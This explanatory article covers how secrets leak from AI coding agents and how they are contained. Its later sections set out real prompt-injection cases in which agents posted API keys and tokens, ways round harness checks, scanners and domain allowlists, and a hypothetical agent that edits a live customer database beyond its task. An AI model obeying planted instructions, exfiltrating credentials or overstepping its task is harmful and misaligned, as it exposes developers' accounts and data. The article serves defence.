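# Giving AI agents API keys and Docker access: how secrets leak, how containers fail to contain, and how to grant less

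## What an agent, its environment and its containers are

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files, install packages and run test suites on real computers. For this work they are often given API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services. They are often also allowed to start containers through Docker, a widely used tool for running software together with the files it depends on. Granting both is a habit from ordinary software development, but it gives the agent more access than most people intend. Any command the agent runs can read a key kept in the usual place, and control of Docker can amount to control of the machine.

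### One task through the loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else, including running commands. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

Suppose a developer's web application has a failing test, and she asks an agent to fix it and open a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review) on the code-hosting service GitHub. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such a request. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders commands may write to and whether they can use the network, the current folder, and finally the request itself. It sends the prompt to the model provider. The reply is either a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a request for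 a tool call, typically a shell command with a folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In this example, the calls run the test suite to get the error, read a source file, edit it and rerun the tests. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls.

The text the model reads at each step is its context. Bolin explains that each time Codex calls the model, it resends the whole previous prompt along with any new text, until the conversation passes a size limit and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A password that a test prints in an error message therefore leaves the machine on the next call, and usually on many calls after it.

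Before it runs a command, the harness may ask the developer for approval. It may also confine the command to a sandbox, which limits the files the command can touch and its egress, meaning the network traffic it can send out. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine gives commands no network access and lets them write only in the current workspace. But the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, Bolin notes, and tools that outside programs supply have to enforce their own limits. Approval is limited too. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see what the resulting process then does. For example, a developer who approves a one-line command to run the tests may be allowing thousands of lines of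 code to run, some of it written by people the developer has never heard of.

### Two kinds of key

A secret is any value that grants access, and this small job involves several. The harness needs a key for the model provider because every call to the model is made under an account. Anthropic's *Environment variables* documents that Claude Code can take this key from a setting named `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and attach it to each request. The task itself needs a GitHub token to push the change and a database password because the tests read from a database.

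The harness uses the provider key between the agent's commands, and the commands themselves, such as running the test suite or the version-control program, never need it. If the application being developed calls a language model, its tests do need such a key, but that is a task key, and the developer can issue a separate one. Task keys are harder to keep away from commands, because pushing a branch requires authority over the repository.

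In practice the two kinds end up in the same place. OpenAI instructs Mac and Linux users to put the provider key in the shell's start-up file, so every new terminal, and every program started from it, can read the key. OpenAI warns that if a developer runs Codex inside a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything available in that container, including Codex's credentials.

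### How keys reach every command

The usual place for a key is an environment variable, a named value attached to a running process. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page, the environment is a list of strings, by convention in the form `name=value`, and a child process inherits a copy of its parent's list. In the example, the developer's terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner starts any helpers it uses. Each process inherits the GitHub token without anyone deciding to pass it on.

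Linux attaches no permissions to individual variables, so a process can read everything in its own environment. Only the parent process can withhold variables, by starting a child with a different list, and a harness can do this for the commands it runs. Most programs pass on all the variables they have. Each child holds its own copy, so deleting a variable from the parent later doesn't affect children that are already running. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a variable removed from Claude Code's settings file stays set until the next launch.

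Developers adopted this arrangement to keep secrets out of source code. *III. Config*, part of The Twelve-Factor App, a guide to building web applications, argues that credentials should be separate from code because they differ between a developer's laptop and the live service, while the code stays the same. It proposes testing this separation by asking whether the owners could publish the code at any moment without compromising a credential. Separate configuration files nearly pass, but people commit them to the repository by mistake. There is little chance of doing that with environment variables, which also work in any programming language.

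All of this protects keys from people who read the code, but not from programs that run in the environment. That was enough when the only such program was the application. It isn't enough for an agent's harness, which runs commands that nobody chose in advance. The Linux manual page does warn, "Clearly there is a security risk here", but this refers to users who trick a program by feeding it strange values, not to a program passing its secrets to whatever it starts.

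A leaked key is useful to a thief because it is usually a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines this as a token that any party in possession of it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. OpenAI's API keys work this way, so a request from a thief's computer carries the same credential as one from the developer's. The token's scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, determines what the thief can do. The owner can revoke the key once somebody notices the theft, and OpenAI says revocation takes effect in a few seconds.

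### Containers, the Docker daemon and its socket

The tests in the example need a database, and developers often start a temporary one in a container. A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. The kernel imposes the restrictions. It is the core of the operating system, and every program reaches files, memory and the network through it. The kernel gives the processes in a container their own file tree, list of running programs and network addresses. It can also cap their memory and processor time, and it refuses certain requests that could affect the rest of the system.

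A container shares the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. Code inside a container can attack the shared kernel directly, and a flaw in that kernel can expose the entire host. NVIDIA therefore recommends running agents in virtual machines or something close to them.

Processes in a new Docker container get their environment variables from the container's image (its packaged files and settings) and the request to start it. They don't inherit the developer's environment, but a developer whose tests need the database password will often add it by naming it in the request.

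When a developer or an agent runs `docker`, the command sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service that creates the container and applies its restrictions. The daemon normally runs as root, the Linux account that ordinary file permissions don't restrict. The command reaches the daemon through the Docker socket, a special file that programs open to exchange messages with the daemon. In a standard installation, the permissions on that file are the only check. A program that can open the socket can make any request the daemon supports, including one for a container with the host's own files attached, so socket access can equal root on the host.

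An agent that can reach the Docker socket can also run processes outside its sandbox, unless the sandbox blocks the socket. A sandbox confines the agent's commands and the processes they start, which inherit its limits much as they inherit environment variables. A new container doesn't inherit those limits, because the daemon starts it. Codex has a setting that provides a similar block. When the user turns on its network proxy, which is off by default, commands can reach only the local sockets of this type that the user has listed.

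### Where harm comes from

Everything the model knows about its task arrives as text in the context, and much of that text comes from people other than the user. Prompt injection is text from these other sources that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. NVIDIA treats it as the primary threat to coding agents and lists places where an attacker can plant it: repositories, pull requests, version histories, the instruction files that agents read when they start work, and the responses of outside tools. Bolin explains that in Codex, each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. These roles guide the model but aren't enforced the way a kernel enforces limits on a process, so a model that misjudges a paragraph in a bug report can act on it with every permission the harness has given it.

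An attacker doesn't always need to manipulate the model. If the developer's project depends on a malicious package, the package's code runs with the tests and reads the environment directly. Injected instructions and hostile code are both ways for an outsider to cause harm.

A secret can leak by accident, without any outsider involved. If a failing test prints its settings, including the database password, the password ends up in the agent's context and perhaps in a log file, even though the agent did only what the developer asked.

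The remaining source is the agent exceeding its task. For example, an agent that can't get the test to pass might find that the database password also opens the live customer database, and edit records there until the error goes away. It would be pursuing the goal it was given by means its user never authorised, with no planted instruction or malfunctioning program involved. OpenAI's optional automatic reviewer for Codex is a second agent that screens requests to go beyond the sandbox. Its policy suits this case as well as attacks, because the reviewer checks for credential probing and destructive actions, and checks whether the user authorised anything high-risk.

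The distinction matters because some defences cover more routes than others. A model that ignored every injected instruction still wouldn't protect against a malicious package, but keeping a key out of the environment prevents it from leaking from there by any of these routes.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, underlies nearly all the defences. It holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent fixing one repository, for example, should hold a token that works only on that repository. The original argument was mainly that smaller privileges limit the damage from accidents and errors, and it applies equally to attacks. Inherited environments work the opposite way, since a command receives everything in them unless someone removes it.

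A confused deputy is a program that unintentionally uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, so the billing information was lost.

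Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and couldn't indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking for forbidden names wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Least privilege alone doesn't fully solve the problem either, because even if the compiler could write only to its statistics file, a user could still name that file and destroy the statistics. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a permission the user had handed over.

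An agent that reads a stranger's bug report while holding the developer's GitHub token is in the compiler's position, because it can open private repositories that the stranger can't. The Tymshare user could supply only a file name, but the stranger can write whole paragraphs of instructions for a program designed to act on what it reads.

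## How secrets leak from the environment without an attacker

A secret can leak by accident when a program receives it at startup, a test prints it in an error, or a harness saves it with a conversation. Each of these ordinary steps makes a separate copy, and deleting the original does not delete the others.

### From the shell to the commit

In the earlier example, an agent is repairing a failing test that needs a database password. Suppose the developer keeps the password in a `.env` file, a plain text file in the project folder that lists environment variables one per line, and loads the file into her shell before starting the agent. The harness and the commands it runs then inherit copies of the password. Deleting the line from the file later doesn't remove those copies, but they are held in memory and disappear when the processes end.

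A harness may also write the environment to disk. OpenAI's *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions*, a note on a change to Codex's code, describes how Codex saves a snapshot of the developer's interactive shell to a file and loads it before each command, so that commands can use the variables and shortcuts she has set up. Vaughan (2026) reported in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that in July 2026 the snapshot stored every variable in plain text, including passwords, except the two that hold the current and previous folders. Vaughan relied on two bug reports from that month, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. A developer can check her own version by looking in Codex's `shell_snapshots` folder. Existing snapshots keep their copy of a password even after she edits `.env`.

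The next copy appears when a command prints the password. For example, a test that fails to connect may print an error message containing the whole connection string, with the user name, password and server address. The agent can also read the password into its context by opening `.env` to find out which database the tests use. Either way, deleting the variable no longer helps, because the password is now part of the conversation that the harness keeps resending to the model provider. Starting a new conversation stops the resending, but the provider has already received the password.

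How long the provider keeps them depends on the contract, the model and the provider's current policy. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several enterprise customers.

Agents usually save the conversation on the developer's disk as well. OpenAI defines an "ephemeral session" in Codex as a run that doesn't save its state, which implies that other runs do. Vaughan, citing the security company Netwrix, says Claude Code stores the contents of files it reads, including `.env` files, in plain-text transcripts in the user's home folder. A developer who deletes `.env` would also have to delete the transcript and any backups of it to remove the secrets.

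If the same test runs on a build server, the server keeps the output in a log that the whole team may be able to read. A colleague might then paste the error into a chat to ask for help. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and its yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, estimates that 28% of organisations' internal leaks in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in places such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of those leaks as critical, against 43.7% of the leaks that appeared only in code. People often share credentials this way during urgent repairs.

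After reading the full connection string in an error message, the model may paste it into the test's configuration instead of referring to the environment variable by name, which puts the password in the source code. The test passes either way. With the pasted string, it keeps passing even after the developer deletes the variable, so nothing prompts her to look.

Once she commits that file, the copy of the password is very hard to remove. Git, the version-control program, keeps the committed versions of each file, so the password stays in the project's history even if a later commit deletes the line. Anyone who clones the repository gets that history too. If the developer rewrites the history of her own repository, the password still remains in other people's existing clones.

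GitGuardian examined what Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through JavaScript packages, had collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build servers. It found 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. The malware didn't reach the folders where agents keep their memory, so the count excludes any copies agents made there.

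### Debug output in agent skills

An agent skill is an add-on package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job, such as collecting data from web pages. Its code runs with the agent's permissions. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how printed output from skills enters an agent's context, using a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, in February 2026.

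They first searched each skill's text and code for signs of credentials, such as the opening characters of well-known types of API key, and dropped the 8,343 skills that had none. They then kept a skill if its text mentioned a credential close to a verb such as "send" or "log" or resembled an attempt to manipulate the agent or its user, or if its code passed a credential to a function that prints, writes files or uses the network. That left 3,156 skills.

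The researchers ran each skill in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials, uniquely marked so that any leak could be traced. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it read. Of the skills tested, 1,427 behaved suspiciously. Three of the researchers compared the behavior of those skills with their documentation and judged 907 harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious. The 520 careless or malicious skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues.

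Of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, 1,007 (73.5%) involved credentials in printed output or similar responses. These made up 59% of all 1,708 issues. The main cause was debug logging. A programmer building a skill prints a token to check that the login worked, then forgets to remove the line. In a conventional program, the token would appear in the terminal of whoever ran it, but when an agent runs the skill, the token enters the agent's context. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could use planted text to make the agent reveal them.

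Less common mistakes created other copies of credentials. Some skills passed them as command-line arguments, which other processes on the machine can read and a harness may log. One skill wrote a private software-signing key to a temporary folder that any program on the machine could open.

Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked once it reaches a channel that the skill's job doesn't require, whether or not anyone takes it from there. Their totals also mix accidents with leaks that somebody has to provoke. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 exposed a credential when the researchers planted hostile text, but did so in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The other 200, about 1.2% of the sample, leaked in at least two ordinary runs. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution, since only 283 skills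 met that threshold even with the malicious ones included.

In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the leak depended on the text and the code together. For example, a skill's instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's password to a function, and the function might forward whatever it receives to an address that the instructions never mention. Read separately, the instructions describe a normal login and the code sends some text to a server, as many programs do. Only someone who reads both can tell that the text is a password and that the user never agreed to the destination.

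Chen and colleagues conclude that neither a skill's text nor its code reveals such a leak by itself, but their filtering supports a weaker claim. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates triggered both the text search and the code search, so at least 286 of the 397 were first found through just one of them. An ordinary code scanner can therefore often flag a possible leak, but confirming it requires checking both the text and the code. Of the 1,427 suspicious skills, 907 turned out to be harmless.

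Another 107 skills had credentials written into the package. In 72% of these cases, the commit messages showed signs of AI assistance. The paper suggests that coding assistants are spreading the habit, but it doesn't report how often the same signs appear in skills without such credentials. That share could be just as high, since all of these skills are add-ons for AI agents.

### Secrets in public commits

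GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly rise it has recorded. The number of public commits grew faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. It thinks developers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to see the code.

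Agents have added at least one new place for secrets to leak from: configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. These files often contain a key for each tool. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Setup guides for several popular tools show the key written directly into the file, so a developer can leak one by following the instructions and committing the result.

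GitGuardian also compared AI-assisted commits with the rest. It counts a commit as AI-assisted if an AI agent made it under its own GitHub identity, or if the commit message lists an AI tool's email address as co-author. The widely quoted doubling in the rate of leaked secrets covers only one tool, Claude Code. Of the commits that listed it as co-author, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

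The gap doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks. Developers can commit AI-written code without the co-author line, and GitGuardian then can't tell it from human work. From April the Claude Code commits were also about twice as long as the others on average, which gave each one more chances to contain a secret. The projects may differ too. An application built around several paid services has more keys that could leak than a sorting library does, whoever writes the code. A person also made the final commit, so either the model or the developer may have put the key in the file. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool.

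The monthly figures weaken the comparison further. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) and fell to 13 by December, about level with human commits. GitGuardian suggests that the rate fell because of a better model, released in late September, or better working habits around it. But the yearly rate of 3.2% is higher than even the August peak, which is impossible for an average of the monthly rates. It should be well below the peak, because about a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits date from December, when the rate was low. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy. At most, its data suggest that commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets more often than human commits for part of 2025.

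### Grok Build's repository uploads

A harness can also send out secrets that were never in the environment or the context. An independent researcher, cereblab, recorded the network traffic of xAI's coding agent while it worked on projects containing fake secrets (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). Cloud-based agents generally send the files they open to the model, and when Grok Build read a `.env` file, it sent the contents unredacted. It also made a separate upload to a storage service, regardless of what the model had read.

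In one test, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files, but it still uploaded the entire repository with its history. When cereblab rebuilt the repository from the intercepted upload, it recovered a marker planted in a file that the agent had never opened. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. With a 12-gigabyte project, the model received 192 kilobytes, while the upload to storage had passed 5 gigabytes when cereblab stopped recording. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it controlled training.

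If the developer in the example had once committed her database password and deleted it a year later, Grok Build would still have sent it to xAI with the rest of the Git history. The recordings don't show that xAI trained on the uploads, and cereblab didn't test whether they included files that Git ignores. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in a home folder and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, which log in to other machines, and a password manager's database. The user's account goes beyond what cereblab captured.

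According to The Hacker News (2026), xAI switched off the uploads from its own servers on 13 July, without updating the program, and cereblab saw none in six further tests. xAI published the source code two days later, and Willison found remnants of the upload code that appeared to be disabled. The company also promised to delete everything it had collected, but Axios reported at the time that it was unclear how long xAI had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it and how customers could verify the deletion. In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repositories.

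### Rotating the key

Rotating a key means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. Once the service rejects the old key, every copy of it stops working, including copies the developer doesn't know about. Deletion fails because she would have to find every copy, and some are beyond her reach, such as those in the provider's records and her colleagues' clones of the repository.

After Chen and colleagues reported the credentials they had found, developers removed most of them from the original repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. xAI's users can't rely on its promise of deletion either, since they can't check it. The Hacker News advises them to rotate any secret that Grok Build could have sent, including those they committed and later deleted.

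Many owners never replace a leaked key. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key means changing it in every build system, container image and colleague's setup that uses it, and anything the owner overlooks will break. Teams put this off because the copies are too scattered to update easily, which is also why deleting them all is hopeless.

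Rotating the password doesn't undo anything somebody has already done with the old one, and it doesn't fix the cause of the leak. If the test still prints its settings when it fails, the next failure will put the new password in the agent's context.

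## How attackers make an agent give up its credentials

If an agent can reach a key and also reads text from strangers, an attacker can steal the key by putting a request in that text, without breaking into the machine that holds it. In 2026, security researchers got credentials this way from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

### Three conditions for theft

An outsider can trick an agent into giving up its credentials only if the agent reads text the outsider can write, has access to the credentials, and can send data where the outsider can read it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) described the same combination as untrusted content, private data and the ability to communicate externally.

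Suppose the developer's project is public, and her agent looks for clues to the failing test in the project's GitHub issues, where anyone can post bug reports and requests. In one issue, an attacker has written a paragraph asking agents for the database password. The agent has the password in its environment, and if it includes the password in the pull request it is about to open, strangers can read it.

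Removing any one condition stops the attack. If the agent reads only what colleagues write, the stranger can't give it instructions. If it can't reach the password, it can't hand it over even when it follows the stranger's instructions. If its output goes only to the developer, the stranger never sees the password. None of these protections depends on the model noticing the trick. The cloud-security company Wiz recommends planning on that basis in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, which assumes that an attacker who controls an agent's input will succeed in injecting instructions.

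Other attacks need fewer conditions. For example, an attacker can plant text that instructs an agent to delete files, which doesn't require a channel for sending data back. An agent can also leak the data a credential unlocks without revealing the credential. Levi reported in *GitLost* that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and make GitHub's Agentic Workflows pull data from its private ones. Hiding the token from the agent wouldn't prevent this, because the attack works as long as the agent can use the token.

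### Which condition to remove

A code-review agent comments on proposed changes, including changes from strangers. It has to read their text and publish its comments, so the practical step is to keep secrets out of its reach. The agent doesn't need a shell for this work, and without one it has far fewer ways to find a key. A shell is also dangerous in itself because it lets the agent run malicious code. The AI Now Institute showed that attackers could get agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to do this when users asked the agents to assess the code's security.

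A bot that triages issues has to read whatever strangers write, but its useful output can be tiny, so the return channel is the easiest condition to remove. The model can pick one label from a fixed list and leave a separate program to apply it. With eight labels, each issue leaks at most three bits (2³ = 8). A key of 40 random characters drawn from 64 symbols contains 240 bits, so an attacker would need at least 80 successful issues to extract it, and the maintainers might well notice. This limit no longer holds if the bot also writes a free-text explanation or if the job prints the agent's output in a public log.

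Wiz also recommends controlling who can supply an agent's input, but a triage bot is of little use if it ignores issues from strangers. These checks can also fail. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude Code's GitHub integration didn't verify that a human account had triggered it, so outsiders could feed text to jobs such as the issue triage in Anthropic's own repository.

A local coding assistant needs some of the developer's keys to push code and run tests, and it reads documentation and packages from all over the internet, so the practical thing to limit is its outgoing traffic. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code sends internet traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which permits listed domains and asks the user about new ones. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes how Mozilla's 0Din researchers built a repository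 whose setup notes led Claude Code to open a connection that gave them control of the developer's machine. A proxy that permits only the project's usual domains would refuse a connection to an unfamiliar server.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack that worked on three agents running on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a project's automated jobs when something happens in its repository. He had tested two of the agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hijacked machines. GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attack needed no such server. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

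Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Its harness copied each pull request's title straight into the prompt, started Claude Code without restricting its tools, and passed it every environment variable. Guan opened a pull request with instructions in the title. The agent ran commands, found the Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, and posted them in a comment as a security finding. The same output went into the job's log, which maintainers rarely check.

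Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and paid Guan $100. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added warnings to the documentation and blocked the command that lists running processes. Guan objected that other commands reveal the same information. He hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but the agent still had far more tools than a security review needs.

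Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues and carries out routine coding tasks, put an issue's title, body and comments into its prompt. The researchers posted an issue and a series of escalating comments, including text that imitated a section of the agent's instructions. Gemini replied with a public comment containing its own API key. Google paid $1,337 and added further warnings to the agent's standing instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that this left the threat unchanged, because the agent kept the same tools.

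GitHub Copilot Agent writes a pull request for any issue a maintainer assigns to it. The researchers hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's page doesn't display, so the maintainer saw only an ordinary request. GitHub had defended the agent by removing sensitive variables from its shell's environment, scanning commits for secrets before uploading them, and blocking traffic to unlisted domains.

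All three defenses failed. The shell could inspect other processes on the same machine, which still held the full environment. The scanner looked for the characters that GitHub tokens usually start with, but the agent had saved the tokens in a different form. The firewall allowed traffic to github.com, so the agent could include the file of stolen credentials in its pull request. It held four credentials, including a GitHub token and a personal access token, which acts on behalf of a user's account.

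GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with the code of GitHub's filter, which showed that the company had tried to prevent the reported exposure. GitHub then reopened the report, paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* adds that GitHub had published a plan in March that included narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

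Guan showed that each attack could work, but not how often the models complied. The attack on the review agent also depends on maintainers overriding a GitHub default, which withholds a project's secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks. Maintainers who want the agent to review those pull requests have a reason to override it, because the agent can't run without a provider key.

### Findings in the vendors' own repositories

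In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented related findings at the Black Hat security conference. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex on the vendors' own GitHub repositories with the default settings. Witts (2026) pointed out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a careless user. The defaults matter because other projects copy them. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code's GitHub integration.

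Meged found three flaws in that integration, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The harness ran 23 checks on every command, but they treated one option as plain text, while the version-control program treated it as the location of a program to run. This let Meged run code of his choice. After Anthropic removed the shell, he extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically. His third attack used public download counts on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

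As in Copilot, a command in Gemini CLI could read secrets that the harness had removed from that command's environment. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), also lists ways around the restrictions on which tools the agent can use. Google gave the problem the maximum severity rating, 10.0, and changed how the program decides what to trust when it runs unattended.

The Codex job worked in two stages that shared a folder. An attacker could get the first stage to write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing guidance for agents, and the more privileged second stage would then follow them. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, says the main risk here is lasting control of the agent, not credential theft. OpenAI split its own job into isolated stages, but other projects whose stages share a folder may still have the problem.

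According to Meged, each step looked safe when the harness approved it, but a later step relied on that approval to do something more dangerous. In an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he gave the example of a harness that approves a harmless-looking command and then publishes the output by default. Neither decision is wrong alone, but together they leak a secret. He credited Anthropic with real fixes and generous payments, but thought that paying for one bug at a time let the company treat a recurring design problem as closed. His three rounds support this view, at least for Claude Code, because each fix blocked one route but left the agent with access to secrets while it read strangers' text.

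### Allowed domains as a return channel

Copilot's firewall blocked unknown domains as GitHub intended, but the credentials still got out through github.com, which was on the list of permitted domains. Such a list controls which servers an agent can contact, but not who can read what the agent writes there. Private repositories, public repositories and the attacker's own account are all on github.com. GitHub couldn't remove the domain from the list because Copilot has to deliver pull requests there.

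An attacker can extract secrets through a website even when the agent posts nothing there. Claude Code's web-fetching tool was approved to fetch any page on huggingface.co, including pages an attacker controls. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the site counted the agent's requests as downloads, so an attacker could make the agent encode a secret in public download statistics. The flaw affected Claude Code versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163.

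Anthropic lets users replace the proxy's domain list with their own rules for outgoing traffic. A developer could use these to allow access to only one repository, which would stop a local assistant from posting to an attacker's account. This wouldn't protect a review agent that has to comment publicly on that same repository, so removing the secret suits that agent better. The proxy can also have faults. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that researchers found two ways around Claude Code's network restrictions.

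### The Nx compromise

Attackers have also used agents to find secrets without planting any text for them to read. Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, has 4.6 million weekly downloads, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The attack on Nx began with a pull request title, as Guan's first attack did, but involved no model at that stage. According to BeyondMachines, a flaw in one of Nx's GitHub Actions jobs let the attackers use the title to extract the token for publishing Nx packages. On 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions, which ran a script on the machines that installed them.

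The script searched for keys, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that it also checked whether the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q were installed. GitGuardian (2025) reports that the attackers tried to use such tools to list the victim's secrets. Here too, the stolen data left through GitHub, where the script uploaded it to new public repositories under the victims' own accounts.

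The attackers took more than 2,000 distinct secrets in the first phase, according to Datadog Security Labs. They then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, which exposed more secrets. Wiz later counted 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories affected over three phases, according to Digitpatrox. These totals cover everything the attackers took or exposed, so they don't show how much the agents contributed.

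The three conditions don't describe this attack well. The agents took their instructions from a program running under the developer's account, which gives a harness little basis for rejecting them. The script could read most of the same files and use the network without the agents, as code in any malicious package can, so the agents mainly reduced the searching it had to do. An agent's sandbox would have contained the script only if the agent had installed the package inside it.

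Pillar Security describes a 2026 campaign that used the technique again. The attacker used a short prompt to make developers' own assistants act against them.

### Refusals, masking and approval

A model may recognise planted instructions, or refuse to print a key whatever reason it is given. That stops some attempts, but an attacker can easily open another issue. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better, although maintainers may notice a flood of strange issues. Sometimes the model has nothing obvious to refuse. SecurityWeek reports that the repository in the 0Din attack contained no malicious instructions or code, and that Claude Code was following what looked like normal installation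 steps.

Masking replaces secrets with placeholders such as asterisks before a program saves or publishes its output. It works well against accidents, such as a test that prints a token in its standard form. To mask a secret, the software must know its exact value or recognise its format. Many database passwords have no recognisable format, and an attacker can ask the agent to alter a value before printing it, which is how the credentials got past Copilot's scanner. Masking also protects only the outputs it covers, so a filter on the job log doesn't remove secrets from a comment or a commit. Meged told Help Net Security that his final route didn't use logs.

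Human approval catches commands that look wrong to the person reading them, such as an upload to an unfamiliar server. But nobody approves each action of agents that triage tickets or watch servers overnight, as Meged pointed out in his talk, according to the notes in *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. When someone is present, they can approve only what they see. The maintainer who assigned Guan's issue to Copilot couldn't see the important part of the request they approved. Claude Code didn't ask for approval to access Hugging Face because the site was already on its list of allowed sites.

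A developer asked to approve hundreds of tool calls soon stops reading them, so asking about every step isn't a good solution. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode, which lets Claude Code take many actions without asking, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Developers who get fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but they also see fewer of the harmless-looking steps that can combine into a leak.

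## Filtering which variables an agent's commands can see

The simplest defence is to give the agent's commands fewer variables. A harness needs its provider key to call the model, but its commands don't have to inherit that key. A parent process chooses which variables its children receive, so the harness can keep the key and start each command without it. The test runner in the example then has no provider key to print, and a malicious package running with the tests doesn't inherit one.

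The idea also applies outside agents. Fromager, a tool for building Python packages, runs setup scripts written by strangers, and its developers describe a filter that removes passwords and tokens before those scripts start. They compare it to `sudo`, the Unix command for running a program as another user, which can be set to keep or delete particular variables. They also expect the filter to make builds more predictable, because stray settings in one developer's shell can no longer change the result.

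### How Codex builds a command's environment

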